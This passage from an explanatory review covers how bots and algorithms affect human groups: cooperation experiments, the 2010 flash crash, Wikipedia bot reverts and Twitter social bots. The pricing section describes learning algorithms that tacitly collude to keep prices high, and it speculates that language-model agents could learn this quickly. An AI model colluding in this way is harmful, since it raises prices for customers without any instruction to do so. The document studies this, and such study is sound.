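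Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute the poor result to the bots processing information less efficiently and adapting more slowly than people. They conclude that simple noisy bots may help more than bots that superficially imitate people and cannot learn. The experiment can't establish this, because the bots were also pursuing the wrong goal. Their rule came from an earlier game in which everybody shared the aim of completing all three clusters. In the new game, a cluster of six already earned points, and the bots kept requesting swaps that broke up such clusters. Takko and colleagues themselves suggest this mismatch as a possible cause.

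The order of play may also have affected the results. All the human-only games came first in a four-hour session, so tired players may have done worse in later games, although practice would have helped them. The two mixed arrangements also had different players. One arrangement put five people and five bots in every team, and the other had one human team, one mixed team and one team of bots. The evenly mixed teams seemed to do worse, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is between only five games and four.

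### Bots that cooperate

In a social dilemma, people may know how to cooperate and still prefer not to. An obvious remedy is to add bots that always contribute.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, ran a public goods game on networks of 24 players with five neighbours each. In each of ten rounds, every player received 10 points and decided how many to share with the neighbourhood. In some games the experimenters secretly controlled four players. When these four always gave everything and were spread out so that each person had one as a neighbour, the 20 human players contributed more than people did in all-human games. When the four always gave nothing, people contributed less.

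In another series, the experimenters kept four full contributors but placed them in two adjacent pairs. People with two of them as neighbours still gave more than people with none, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that having too many generous neighbours encourages people to free ride. People two steps away from the bots gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games, so the increase in giving did not spread beyond direct neighbours.

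Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, gave bots some influence over who was connected to whom. Groups of 16 people played a 30-round game. In each round, a person could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or give nothing. A few randomly chosen pairs could also form or cut a tie. Without bots, the share of cooperators fell from 65.1% to 36.4%.

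The experimenters then attached one bot to each person. Bots that always cooperated did not stop the decline, and neither did bots that played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then repeating the person's previous choice. Other bots always cooperated and also offered people extra chances to change their ties. These bots used one of three rules:

- Bots that offered changes at random kept cooperation steady, at 67.2% in the first round and 68.1% in the last.
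- Bots that introduced people only to cooperators made matters worse, and cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%.
- Bots that offered people a chance to leave a defector raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%.

All three kinds of bot offered the same number of extra changes, so the random version is the right comparison for the others. Random offers alone prevented a fall of nearly 29 points, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the additional chances to change partners. Choosing ties with defectors as the ones to cut added another 18 points. Chance probably enlarged this last figure, because the eight groups in that condition began below the 68.2% average for all conditions. Measured from that average, their gain is about 11 points.

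A second experiment used a single bot with five ties. The bot cut ties with defectors and formed ties with cooperators. It also suggested that cooperators drop any defecting neighbours, and introduced them to other cooperators once they had no defecting neighbours left. Cooperation again rose above the level in human-only groups.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) had people delegate their decisions to artificial agents in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must contribute enough in total to avoid a likely loss. Yasseri and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that delegation can encourage prosocial behaviour under some conditions.

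| Experiment and machine | Disclosure | Placement | Power to change ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts, full contributors | Covert | Spread out, one next to each person | None | People contributed more |
| Suri and Watts, full contributors | Covert | Two adjacent pairs | None | Smaller rise beside two bots, none two steps away |
| Shirado and Christakis (2020), always cooperating or tit-for-tat | Covert | One attached to each person | None | Cooperation still declined |
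| Shirado and Christakis (2020), introductions to cooperators | Covert | One attached to each person | Could offer new ties | Cooperation fell to 31.7% |
| Shirado and Christakis (2020), leaving defectors | Covert, then overt | One attached to each person | Could offer to cut ties | Cooperation rose to 79.4% when covert, and the benefit held when overt |
| Shirado and Christakis (2020), single bot | Covert | Five ties, which it could move | Could offer both | Cooperation rose |
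| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, delegation | Known to the person delegating | In the person's own place | None | More prosocial behaviour under some conditions |

The 2024 review describes the single bot as overt, but people did not know about it, so the table differs from the review on this point. The experimenters labelled bots only in an extra version of the 16-bot experiment, where the bots offered people a chance to leave defectors. That version shows that a group intervention can work despite the machine penalty. The bots relied on people wanting to be rid of a free rider, not on people returning the bots' kindness. Bots that rely on example alone seem more vulnerable to the penalty. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite one experiment in which groups with identifiable bots did no better than human-only groups. In another, people knew that bots were present but could not pick them out,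 and cooperation rose slightly among the bots' direct neighbours but not significantly across the network.

Bots that always gave the full amount helped in 2011 but failed in 2020. Disclosure cannot explain the difference, because people weren't told about the bots in either experiment. Nor can the amount of contact, because one in five neighbours was a bot in the first experiment and about one in 5.4 in the second. However, the two studies measured success differently. Suri and Watts compared how much people gave with and without bots, while Shirado and Christakis asked whether cooperation stopped declining. Bots could raise the level of cooperation without stopping its decline. The later game was also three times as long and let players give only to everybody or to nobody.

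### An effect that outlasted the machine

Even when a machine isn't a player, it can change how two people treat each other by taking over part of what they do. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a repeated coordination task. The experimenters varied whether the vehicles helped with braking or steering and whether the drivers could communicate.

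When two drivers meet repeatedly on a narrow road, one of them can give way this time and expect the other to do so next time. Steering assistance suppressed this turn-taking, even after the experimenters switched the assistance off. A plausible explanation is that a driver can't show courtesy when the vehicle makes the avoiding movement, so the other driver has nothing to repay. The lasting effect is a nearly pure example of a third-order difference, because no machine was present in the later rounds to cause it directly. A test that ended with the last assisted round would have missed it. A single session of driving can't show how long the effect would last outside the laboratory.

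### What evolutionary models add

Evolutionary models can simulate a mixed population for much longer than an experiment can run. The simulated people copy others, usually favouring those who earn more, rather than reasoning about the game. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that persistently prosocial bots promote fairness and cooperation in such simulations, and that the effect is stronger when people are more prone to imitate. Santos and colleagues (2019) used such models to study the evolution of fairness, and Guo and colleagues (2023) used them to study cooperation.

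A minimal model, invented here for illustration, shows how much depends on the copying rule. Suppose a share z of a large population consists of bots that always cooperate. Cooperating costs c and benefits a randomly chosen partner, so a defector always earns c more than a cooperator. Now and then a person looks at one randomly chosen member of the population and copies that member's choice with probability

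1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other member earns. The number β, called the intensity of selection, sets how much earnings matter. If β is 0 people copy on the toss of a coin, and if it is very large they copy only those who earn more. In the long run, people switch to cooperation as often as they abandon it, which happens when the share of people who cooperate is

x = z / [(1 − z)(e^(βc) − 1)].

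If the formula gives more than 1, everybody cooperates.

With 10% bots, the whole population ends up cooperating when βc = 0.1, but only about 6% of people do when βc = 1. In both cases a defector still earns c more than a cooperator, so the bots succeed only because people sometimes copy somebody who earns less than they do. If people recognise the bots and refuse to copy them, cooperation dies out in both cases.

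The model assumes a lot about imitation, and the evidence from Suri and Watts goes against part of it. In the model, adding cooperating bots always increases cooperation, but in the experiment people with two fully cooperative neighbours gave less than people with one. Such copying rules leave out the possibility that people see generosity and decide to exploit it. Han and colleagues therefore want modellers to connect these long-run dynamics with short behavioural experiments.

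Hintze and Adami (2026) modelled bots that mimic the players in a public goods game, and Yasseri and colleagues report that such bots lowered the threshold for cooperation. Mimicry can change whether contributing is profitable. In the four-player game described earlier, each coin returns only half a coin to its giver. If one of the other players is a bot that matches a particular person's contribution, each coin from that person puts two coins in the pot. These are doubled to four, and the person gets one back, so giving costs nothing. With two such bots, each coin returns one and a half, so even a selfish person should contribute.

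The same reasoning helps explain why tit-for-tat bots failed in the 2020 experiment. A person there had 5.4 neighbours on average, only one of them a bot, and had to treat them all alike. Cooperating cost about 27 cents per round, while the bot's cooperation in return was worth 10 cents, too little on its own to make cooperating worthwhile.

### Do machines help by offsetting human weaknesses?

Many of the successes fit the rule that machines help a group when they offset a human weakness. People who colour a network settle on a solution too early, and noisy bots keep them searching. Cooperation between people decays, and S++ sustained it. Tsvetkova and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that bots unlike humans can move a group out of an inferior solution. The rule also fits the colouring experiment's findings that bots without noise, which shared the human weakness, did not help and that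 noisy bots helped most when solutions were hard to find.

But although the rule explains known results, it has a poor record of predicting new ones. Takko and colleagues in effect tested it. They expected mixed groups to finish sooner because the bots would move more than cautious people, but the mixed groups did worse. The introductions to cooperators in the 2020 experiment were similarly meant to encourage defectors who lacked cooperative neighbours, and cooperation collapsed. Yet such introductions eventually made up more than half of the single bot's interventions, in groups where cooperation rose. The difference was in the timing, which the rule does not cover. The single bot made introductions only after a person's defecting neighbours had gone. Steering assistance makes up for the limits of human drivers, but it also removed their opportunities to be considerate.

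No result could count against the rule if someone could redescribe each failure to fit it, for example by saying that caution in Takko's game and a cooperator's distance from defectors were really strengths. A weakness would then be whatever the machine happened to improve. The rule also gives no quantities, so it doesn't explain why 10% noise should help and 30% should not, or why one generous neighbour should do more good than two.

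A testable version of this claim would state in advance what weakness human-only groups have, what the machine changes (such as the payoffs, the ties or the available moves), and how people are likely to respond. The tit-for-tat bots allow such a prediction. With the payoffs of the 2020 experiment, the bots' reciprocation alone makes cooperation profitable only if they are more than half of a person's neighbours. An experimenter could vary the bots' share to see whether cooperation begins to hold near that threshold, and then label the bots to see how far the machine penalty shifts the threshold.

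## What have trading and pricing algorithms done to markets that include people?

People have shared financial markets with fast trading programs since the mid-1990s, far longer than the hour or so that experiments on groups usually last. High-frequency trading programs rapidly place large volumes of trades to exploit small mispricings before they disappear. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that these programs have come to dominate stock, currency and futures markets around the world. The US stock market regulator (SEC, 2014) cited estimates that typically put high-frequency trading above half of the volume in US-listed shares. The futures regulator (CFTC, 2019) reported that automated trading, which includes slower programs, had grown from 54.1% to 67.6% of metals futures trading.

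These figures measure trading volume, not the number of traders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every trade in one large futures market over four days in May 2010. More than 15,000 accounts took part. On the first three days, about 15 automated accounts, roughly a thousandth of the total, accounted for 34% of the volume.

### What the programs improve

Many fast programs act as market makers, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, so that people who want to sell at once do not have to wait for a buyer. If the two prices are $99.95 and $100.05, buying a share and selling it again costs 10 cents. If competition between programs moves the prices to $99.99 and $100.01, it costs 2 cents. A market is called liquid when people can trade quickly without moving the price much.

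The programs also help price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what traders know. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, high-frequency programs tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, which usually reduces volatility in the short term. The programs may increase volatility over longer periods.

Automation does not guarantee these benefits. The review cites research in which neither programs that bid at random nor programs that maximised profit using beliefs learned from past trades improved the market. Programs that place misleading orders made it worse. Even efficient programs may profit at the expense of human traders. People can also respond badly to trading programs. In an online cryptocurrency marketplace, traders followed a bot's purchases with their own. On a Chinese lending platform, automated investment led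 people to scrutinise loans for longer without earning better returns.

Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) found that people trade more rationally when they expect algorithms in the market, and the 2024 review links this kind of effect to smaller price bubbles. One plausible reason is that overpriced shares seem harder to resell. Someone may pay $12 for a share worth $10 if they expect a more confused buyer to pay $13 later, but they have less reason to do so if the next buyer may be a program that calculates the share's value. This is a third-order difference because expecting algorithms can change even a trade between two people.

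### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 share index or protect themselves against a fall in it. Each contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC staff, 2010) reconstructed the sequence of events from trading records and interviews. In the table, "fast traders" are high-frequency trading firms and their programs.

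| Eastern time | What traders and programs did | What happened to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:32 p.m. | Investors sold shares amid worries about European debt | The Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen 55% since the morning |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion | Fast traders, longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs absorbed the first sales |
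| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000 | The E-mini fell about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders bought and resold contracts to each other, trading over 27,000 but adding only about 200 to their holdings | The E-mini fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds | Traders could place, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place |
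| 2:45:33 to 2:51 | The mutual fund's program went on selling | The E-mini stabilised and then rose quickly |
| By 3:08 | Buyers returned | The E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop |

The mutual fund's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Such a rule makes sense if heavy trading means many buyers. But fast traders keep their holdings small, so they soon resold what they had bought, often to each other. CFTC and SEC staff call this a "hot-potato" effect. The reselling raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

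A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose that other business accounts for B contracts a minute, and that fast traders resell each contract from the program k more times. The volume in minute t is then

Vₜ = B + 0.09(1 + k)Vₜ₋₁.

If nobody resells, volume settles at about 1.1 times B. If k is 5, it settles at about 2.2 times B, and the program sells twice as fast even though no new buyer has arrived. Once k passes about 10, volume grows without limit. As with the two booksellers on Amazon, the outcome depends on the product of two rules that different firms chose.

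Arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheap E-minis and selling the corresponding shares or funds. This kind of trading normally keeps prices in the two markets aligned.

A second crisis developed in individual shares while the E-mini was recovering. Many trading firms' programs paused automatically after extreme price moves, and people had to decide whether to resume. They had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading but could trade only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

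Meanwhile, ordinary investors' orders to sell if prices fell too far kept arriving. Some could be filled only against placeholder quotes, which market makers post at absurdly low or high prices to satisfy a duty to quote. Some companies' shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

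### Amplifier or cause?

Tsvetkova and colleagues write that the algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse by amplifying volatility. This claim is about high-frequency traders and can't cover every algorithm involved, because the sale that set off the fall was also automated, using a program and settings that people chose. CFTC and SEC staff conclude that automated execution of a large order can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores prices.

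The evidence about the fast traders comes largely from Kirilenko and colleagues. They used data from the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, meaning accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any time. They labelled the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers, and compared how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second. As prices fell on 6 May, this relationship differed significantly from that of the previous days for the slower market makers, but not for the high-frequency traders.

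The fast traders therefore seem to have behaved as usual when an unusual order arrived, but their usual behaviour was not neutral. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of the purchases that took up a standing offer to sell. They bought 58% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before a price rise, but only 15% of the first 100 at the new price. They were taking the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could, and they sold in the same way before prices fell. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that this speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds in calm markets but worsens a fall when most orders are to sell. They also state there that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In the published version, they describe only how holdings and prices moved together, and draw no causal conclusion from that analysis.

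The intermediaries were also too small to absorb the sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while between 2:32 and 2:45 longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang (2008) in which a market can crash without bad news if a burst of selling exceeds what market makers are willing to hold. That mechanism does not depend on the market makers being machines.

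The size of the order does not explain everything either. The same mutual fund company had sold at least as many contracts in a single sale within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May, the program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the other 40,000 or so after the pause, mostly while the price was rising. Once buyers had returned, the price recovered even though the program was selling at least as fast as before.

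Some details remain in dispute. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders for immediate sale, whereas research by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. It is reasonable on this evidence to describe the fast traders as amplifiers, but the evidence comes from one afternoon, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened without them.

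### Learning to keep prices high

Pricing algorithms could do longer-lasting and less noticeable harm than a flash crash if they keep prices above the level that competition would produce. In simulations reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), competing programs consistently learned to charge such prices without communicating. The result held when sellers had different costs and when demand or the number of sellers varied.

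The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much profit it will earn in the long run if it takes action a in situation s. For a seller, the action is its next price, and the situation can be the prices that everybody charged last time. After each round, the program updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

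Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the prices a′ that the program could charge next. The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts, and δ sets how much future profit counts relative to current profit. The program mostly charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

An invented example with two sellers shows how high prices can last. Each day, each seller chooses a high or a low price. Each earns 10 if both prices are high and 4 if both are low. If only one price is low, the seller charging it earns 14 and the other earns 2. On any single day this is a prisoner's dilemma, with the low price as defection.

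Suppose, however, that both programs have arrived at the same rule: charge the high price if yesterday's prices were equal, and the low price if they differed. With δ = 0.9, keeping the price high for ever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A program that undercuts once earns 14 that day and 4 the next, when both prices are low. After that, both prices are high again. The total is

14 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 100 = 98.6,

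so undercutting loses money. The day of low prices works as a punishment, although no programmer wrote a rule to punish anybody.

Calvano and colleagues found that the programs punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. This pattern is evidence against another explanation for high prices, that the programs have not yet learned that undercutting pays. Programs that had not learned this would not respond to a price cut with a temporary price war.

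As with the booksellers' programs, a test against a fixed price would not reveal the problem. If the other seller's price stayed high whatever happened, undercutting every day would be worth 140 and keeping the price high only 100, so a program that learned in that setting would appear to compete aggressively.

To say how far prices have moved from competition towards monopoly, economists can compare profits with two benchmarks:

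Δ = (π̄ − πₙ) / (πₘ − πₙ),

where π̄ is the average profit, πₙ is the profit under ordinary competition and πₘ is the profit if the sellers acted as one firm. A value of 0 means full competition and a value of 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example πₙ is 4 and πₘ is 10, so programs that averaged 8.8 would score 0.8. The measure concerns sellers' profits only. It does not show how much customers lose.

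A common objection is that such learning takes unrealistically long. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, a seller can face 225 situations and choose among 15 actions in each, so the table has 3,375 entries. Trying every entry 100 times takes at least 337,500 rounds, or about 920 years at one price a day. Even at one price a minute, it takes nearly eight months. During that time the seller often charges bad prices, and costs and demand may change before the table becomes useful. A third seller multiplies the number of entries by 15.

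A firm could avoid much of this cost by first training the program in a simulation, though strategies learned against a simulated competitor might not work against a real one. The objection also applies less to language-model agents, which do not start with an empty table. Their training text includes accounts of price wars and business strategy, so they might need few or no rounds to learn that a price cut invites retaliation.

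### German petrol stations

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had to overcome two difficulties to measure its effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

They did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes) in features of a station's pricing that the software would affect. For instance, a station that abruptly began changing its prices far more often might be using the software. Most of the breaks occurred around when the software became widely available, which supports this way of identifying users.

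The stations had also chosen whether to adopt the software. If owners tended to buy it when they expected their local market to change, margins might have changed without it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its individual stations. This technique, known as instrumental variables, works if headquarters' decisions affect a station's margin only through the software. It would fail if, for example, headquarters introduced the software together with a new supply contract.

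In a 2020 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues report that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. This pattern helps to rule out simpler explanations, such as better demand prediction or a new supply contract, which should have helped stations without competitors too. A webinar notice from the Marketing Science Institute, MSI (2024), puts the increase in margins at 30% in markets with two or three stations where all adopted. At that rate, a station that earned 8 cents a litre would earn 10.4 cents, and a driver would pay €1.20 more for 50 litres if costs stayed the same.

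The study shows what happened to margins but not what the programs had learned. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote it, say elsewhere only that adoption may have softened competition. Faster price responses alone could have had that effect. Suppose one of the two sellers in the earlier example cuts its price in the morning, and the other matches the cut after a fraction f of the day. The first seller then earns 14f + 4(1 − f) that day, which is more than 10 only if f is greater than 0.6. The cut therefore raises the first seller's earnings that day if the competitor notices it the next morning, but lowers them if a program matches it within an hour, which takes only a single if-then rule.

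Tsvetkova and colleagues mention other ways algorithms can lead to higher prices. Better demand forecasts can stabilise a cartel, and competition can weaken when firms' pricing technologies differ or when one firm can commit to a pricing rule.

### When people and programs set prices together

Normann and Sternberg (2023) studied laboratory markets in which people and pricing algorithms competed. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that experiments of this kind found more collusion in markets with algorithms than in markets of people only, and that learning algorithms are often more collusive than people when there are few sellers. A person competing with a program that reliably responds to price cuts faces the same calculation as in the example above, and may learn not to cut prices.

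An algorithm as good at sustaining cooperation as S++ could therefore harm customers. Disclosing that a seller is a program might help them, if the machine penalty made human competitors less willing to keep prices high alongside it.

The laboratory result seems to conflict with the German one. A market with two stations, only one of which has the software, resembles a mixed market, but margins did not rise there. A manager who sets prices a few times a day may react too slowly to learn the program's pattern, whereas laboratory players see the other side's price after every round. The studies also involve different algorithms, so neither result disproves the other.

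### Speed, similarity and intelligence

Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude from markets that regulators should care about the diversity of machines, because machines with similar information, speeds, methods and objectives can cause catastrophes such as flash crashes. On this view, the programs' reaction speed and similarity matter more than the intelligence of each one.

There is fairly good evidence that algorithms affect markets through their speed. The program that set off the 2010 crash followed one crude rule, and buyers and arbitrageurs could not or would not respond quickly enough. Kirilenko and colleagues point to another sudden disruption, in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014, and suggest that such events may be part of the "new normal". Algorithms that quickly match competitors' prices can also support high petrol prices, even without sophisticated learning.

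Similarity matters for a reason that simple statistics can show. Suppose n programs each buy or sell one contract, with equal chances, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The standard deviation of their combined orders, a measure of how large the imbalance between buying and selling typically is, equals

√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

For 100 independent programs, this is 10 contracts. It rises to 33 with a correlation of 0.1, as large as for 1,090 independent programs, and to 100 with a correlation of 1. The increase doesn't require any program to be worse at trading. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that high-frequency programs act more alike than human traders because most react in similar ways to the same public information.

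Firms that build trading agents on the same language model could unintentionally increase correlated behaviour, in which many agents act similarly at once because they share a model, data or objective. Different instructions and private data would reduce the correlation, so the size of the effect has to be measured. The trading records from 2010 can't be used to measure it because they predate such agents.

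Those records are also weaker evidence about similarity than the review suggests. The fast traders all kept their holdings small, which limited how much selling the market could absorb. But the selling accelerated because two different rules interacted. One program sold in proportion to trading volume, and other programs added to that volume by selling what they had bought. A more varied set of programs could contain more pairs of rules that interact this way.

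Sophistication also matters. Programs that bid at random did not improve markets in the research that the review cites, and the programs in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues had to learn the punishment pattern. None of these studies varied speed, similarity and sophistication separately in the same market, so they don't show which of the three matters most. They do show that a simple program can do great damage if other programs react to it faster than people can.

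## What have bots done to online communities?

Wikipedia registers its bots, whereas Twitter (now X) had no effective way to keep out undeclared automated accounts. Researchers have studied bots on both sites for years, but many of their findings about Twitter depend on inferring which accounts were bots.

### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia's bots do repetitive work such as repairing links, checking spelling and removing vandalism. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) examined all edits to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. Over the ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the corresponding average for people was 3. Bots averaged 185 such reverts on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the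 German edition.

Bots also edit far more than people do, so, as Tsvetkova and colleagues noted, these totals do not show that bots were more prone to conflict. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and the gap between the Portuguese and German editions disappeared after adjusting for the number of edits. Pairs of bots tended to revert each other back and forth, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years, whereas between two people one usually did most of the reverting. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

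Geiger and Halfaker, two researchers with more than ten years' experience as Wikipedia volunteers, disagreed. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), they repeated the analysis on seven language editions with several more years of data, and looked at what the bots were doing when they reverted each other.

Wikipedia bots that reverted each other were often maintaining redirects, pages that send readers from an alternative title to the article itself. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. An older redirect now led to a page that was itself a redirect, so a bot called Xqbot pointed it straight at the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot, which ran the same code, pointed the redirect back to the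 original title. The data show DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but only the editors disagreed, over the spacing in the title.

Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts between bots in Wikipedia articles, and 95.8% of them were repairs to redirects or to links between language editions. In 93.9% of cases the other bot never responded, and the median delay before a revert was 62 days. Counting reverts can make even a well-planned operation look like a conflict between bots. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days, because a central database, Wikidata, had made the links they had added unnecessary. Addbot's owner had obtained permission beforehand from the Wikipedia communities concerned.

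Their most cautious estimate is that at most 4% of the reverts between bots were real conflicts. Their narrower estimate is about 0.5%, or roughly 3,000 reverts. It excludes routine maintenance and counts only cases where the same two bots reverted each other more than once on a page, with less than 180 days between an edit and its reversal.

Some of the real conflicts were long or intense. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot added links to lists of mathematical topics in a form that FrescoBot was programmed to shorten. The bots undid each other's work 41 times before anyone noticed. In July 2016 a bug made CyberBot II delete part of a reference whenever it should have added a link to an archived copy. AnomieBOT repaired the references, CyberBot II damaged them again, and the two bots made 396 reverts across 15 pages.

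CyberBot II's edit summaries described these deletions as rescued sources. This is a problem for Geiger and Halfaker's method, which sorted most reverts by the summaries that owners had programmed their bots to leave, though they checked random samples against the actual changes. Halfaker also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, but he and Geiger published their data and code, so others can test the result.

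This reanalysis refutes the claim of widespread fighting. The 2017 study had already suggested that the conflict probably ended in 2013, when the links moved to Wikidata. In their 2024 review, Tsvetkova and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2017 study, accept that most of these encounters were routine maintenance or reflected disagreements between the bots' owners. The narrower finding still stands: two useful bots can undo each other's work for more than two years even though their owners have no quarrel.

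### Getting permission to run a bot

The 2017 study was also wrong to suggest that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. English Wikipedia has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004. Its members are volunteers, some of them bot developers, and the rules they apply are public. As it stood in May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy set out the following process:

1. The owner describes the task and shows that other editors agree it should be done.
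2. A member of the group usually approves a short trial, during which the owner reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes.
3. Other editors comment on the results, and the group approves or rejects the task.
4. An approved bot edits from its own account, which has to be recognisable as automated and to identify the owner.

Approval covers one task, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. The owner remains responsible for any damage the bot causes. A bot should not make more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and any administrator can block an unapproved bot. The policy bars unsupervised bots from most work that depends on context, including spelling corrections, because a bot cannot reliably recognise every exception. Owners do not have to publish their code, although the 2024 review describes the bots as open-source.

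Wikipedia hides approved bots' edits from its list of recent changes by default, so fewer people see their mistakes. Approval also does not prevent every conflict. In one case, an administrator renamed a category of video games and told one bot to move the articles, but forgot to update the page that another bot relied on, so the second bot moved everything back. Its owner noticed, corrected the page and wrote to the first bot's owner, who was easy to identify from the public record of who ran each bot. Geiger and Halfaker found that Wikipedians had already identified and resolved every conflict in the cases they examined. They argue that researchers should study a bot and its developer as one unit, since the developer answers complaints and fixes the code.

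Approval can also settle a dispute between bot owners while leaving people divided over how bots should treat them. For example, researchers have criticised anti-vandalism bots for reverting newcomers' first contributions. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, editors who deal with policing bots mostly complain about the rules the bots enforce.

### When ClueBot NG stopped working

ClueBot NG is a bot that detects and reverts vandalism on Wikipedia. When it went offline unexpectedly, other parts of the site's quality control eventually reverted the vandalism, though more slowly than usual. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute this to the variety of those parts: bots that respond within moments, scripts that work through articles in batches, volunteers who use software to review edits quickly, and volunteers who use an ordinary web browser.

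The outage could still have done harm even though people caught up. Suppose vandals damage 100 pages a day, the bot repairs half of them within a minute, and people repair the rest after an hour. The damage is visible for a total of about 51 page-hours. Without the bot, the total would be 100 page-hours if people could repair the extra pages just as quickly. All the pages would still be repaired, but readers would have about twice as much time to see the vandalism.

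The outage is more direct evidence that diversity helps than the trading records from 2010, because it shows different tools and people taking over when one part failed. However, only one part failed. If every tool relied on the same model to recognise vandalism, one fault could disable them all, and people with browsers would have to do the whole job.

### Bots that pose as people

Twitter's social bots were covert, and their operators used them to promote products, attract followers and spread political messages. In their 2024 review, Tsvetkova and colleagues cite estimates that 9% to 15% of Twitter users were bots, though these figures are historical and do not describe X today. The bots produced more content than people did, mainly by retweeting, but attracted fewer friends and followers.

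The review also gives figures from a study of Twitter during the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. For every 100 interactions, the numbers were:

| | Towards people | Towards bots |
|---|---|---|
| **By people** | 76 | 3 |
| **By bots** | 19 | 2 |

Bots began 21% of the interactions and received 5%. About nine in ten of the interactions that bots began were with people, while fewer than one in 25 of the interactions that people began were with bots. These figures count interactions and don't show whether bots persuaded anyone. If a bot's retweet of a person counts as an interaction, some of the 19% of all interactions that bots began with people may consist of bots repeating what people had already written.

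Even a bot that few people answer can have a large effect if others pass its message on. Suppose a bot persuades five people to share a message, and each person who shares it leads R others to share it on average. If R is less than 1, the total number of people who share it is

5 / (1 − R).

This gives 5 people if R is 0, 25 if R is 0.8 and 100 if R is 0.95. A researcher who counted only direct responses to the bot would find five in each case. Messages that people start spread in the same way, so a bot's advantage must come from something else, such as persistence, numbers or a good choice of targets. Research that the review cites found bots replying to and mentioning influential people soon after a low-credibility story appeared. In the Catalan study, bots at the edge of the network targeted people near its centre and often promoted inflammatory content to only one side.

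Bots could also change a debate by affecting who is willing to speak, even if nobody changes their opinion. In an invented example, 55 people support a proposal and 45 oppose it. Each posts once, but only if their side seems to have at least 40% of the posts. Without bots, everybody posts. If bots add 40 posts against the proposal, its supporters have only 55 of 140 posts, or 39%, so the majority falls silent. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe this possibility, known as a spiral of silence, but their evidence comes from models.

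### Who spreads false news?

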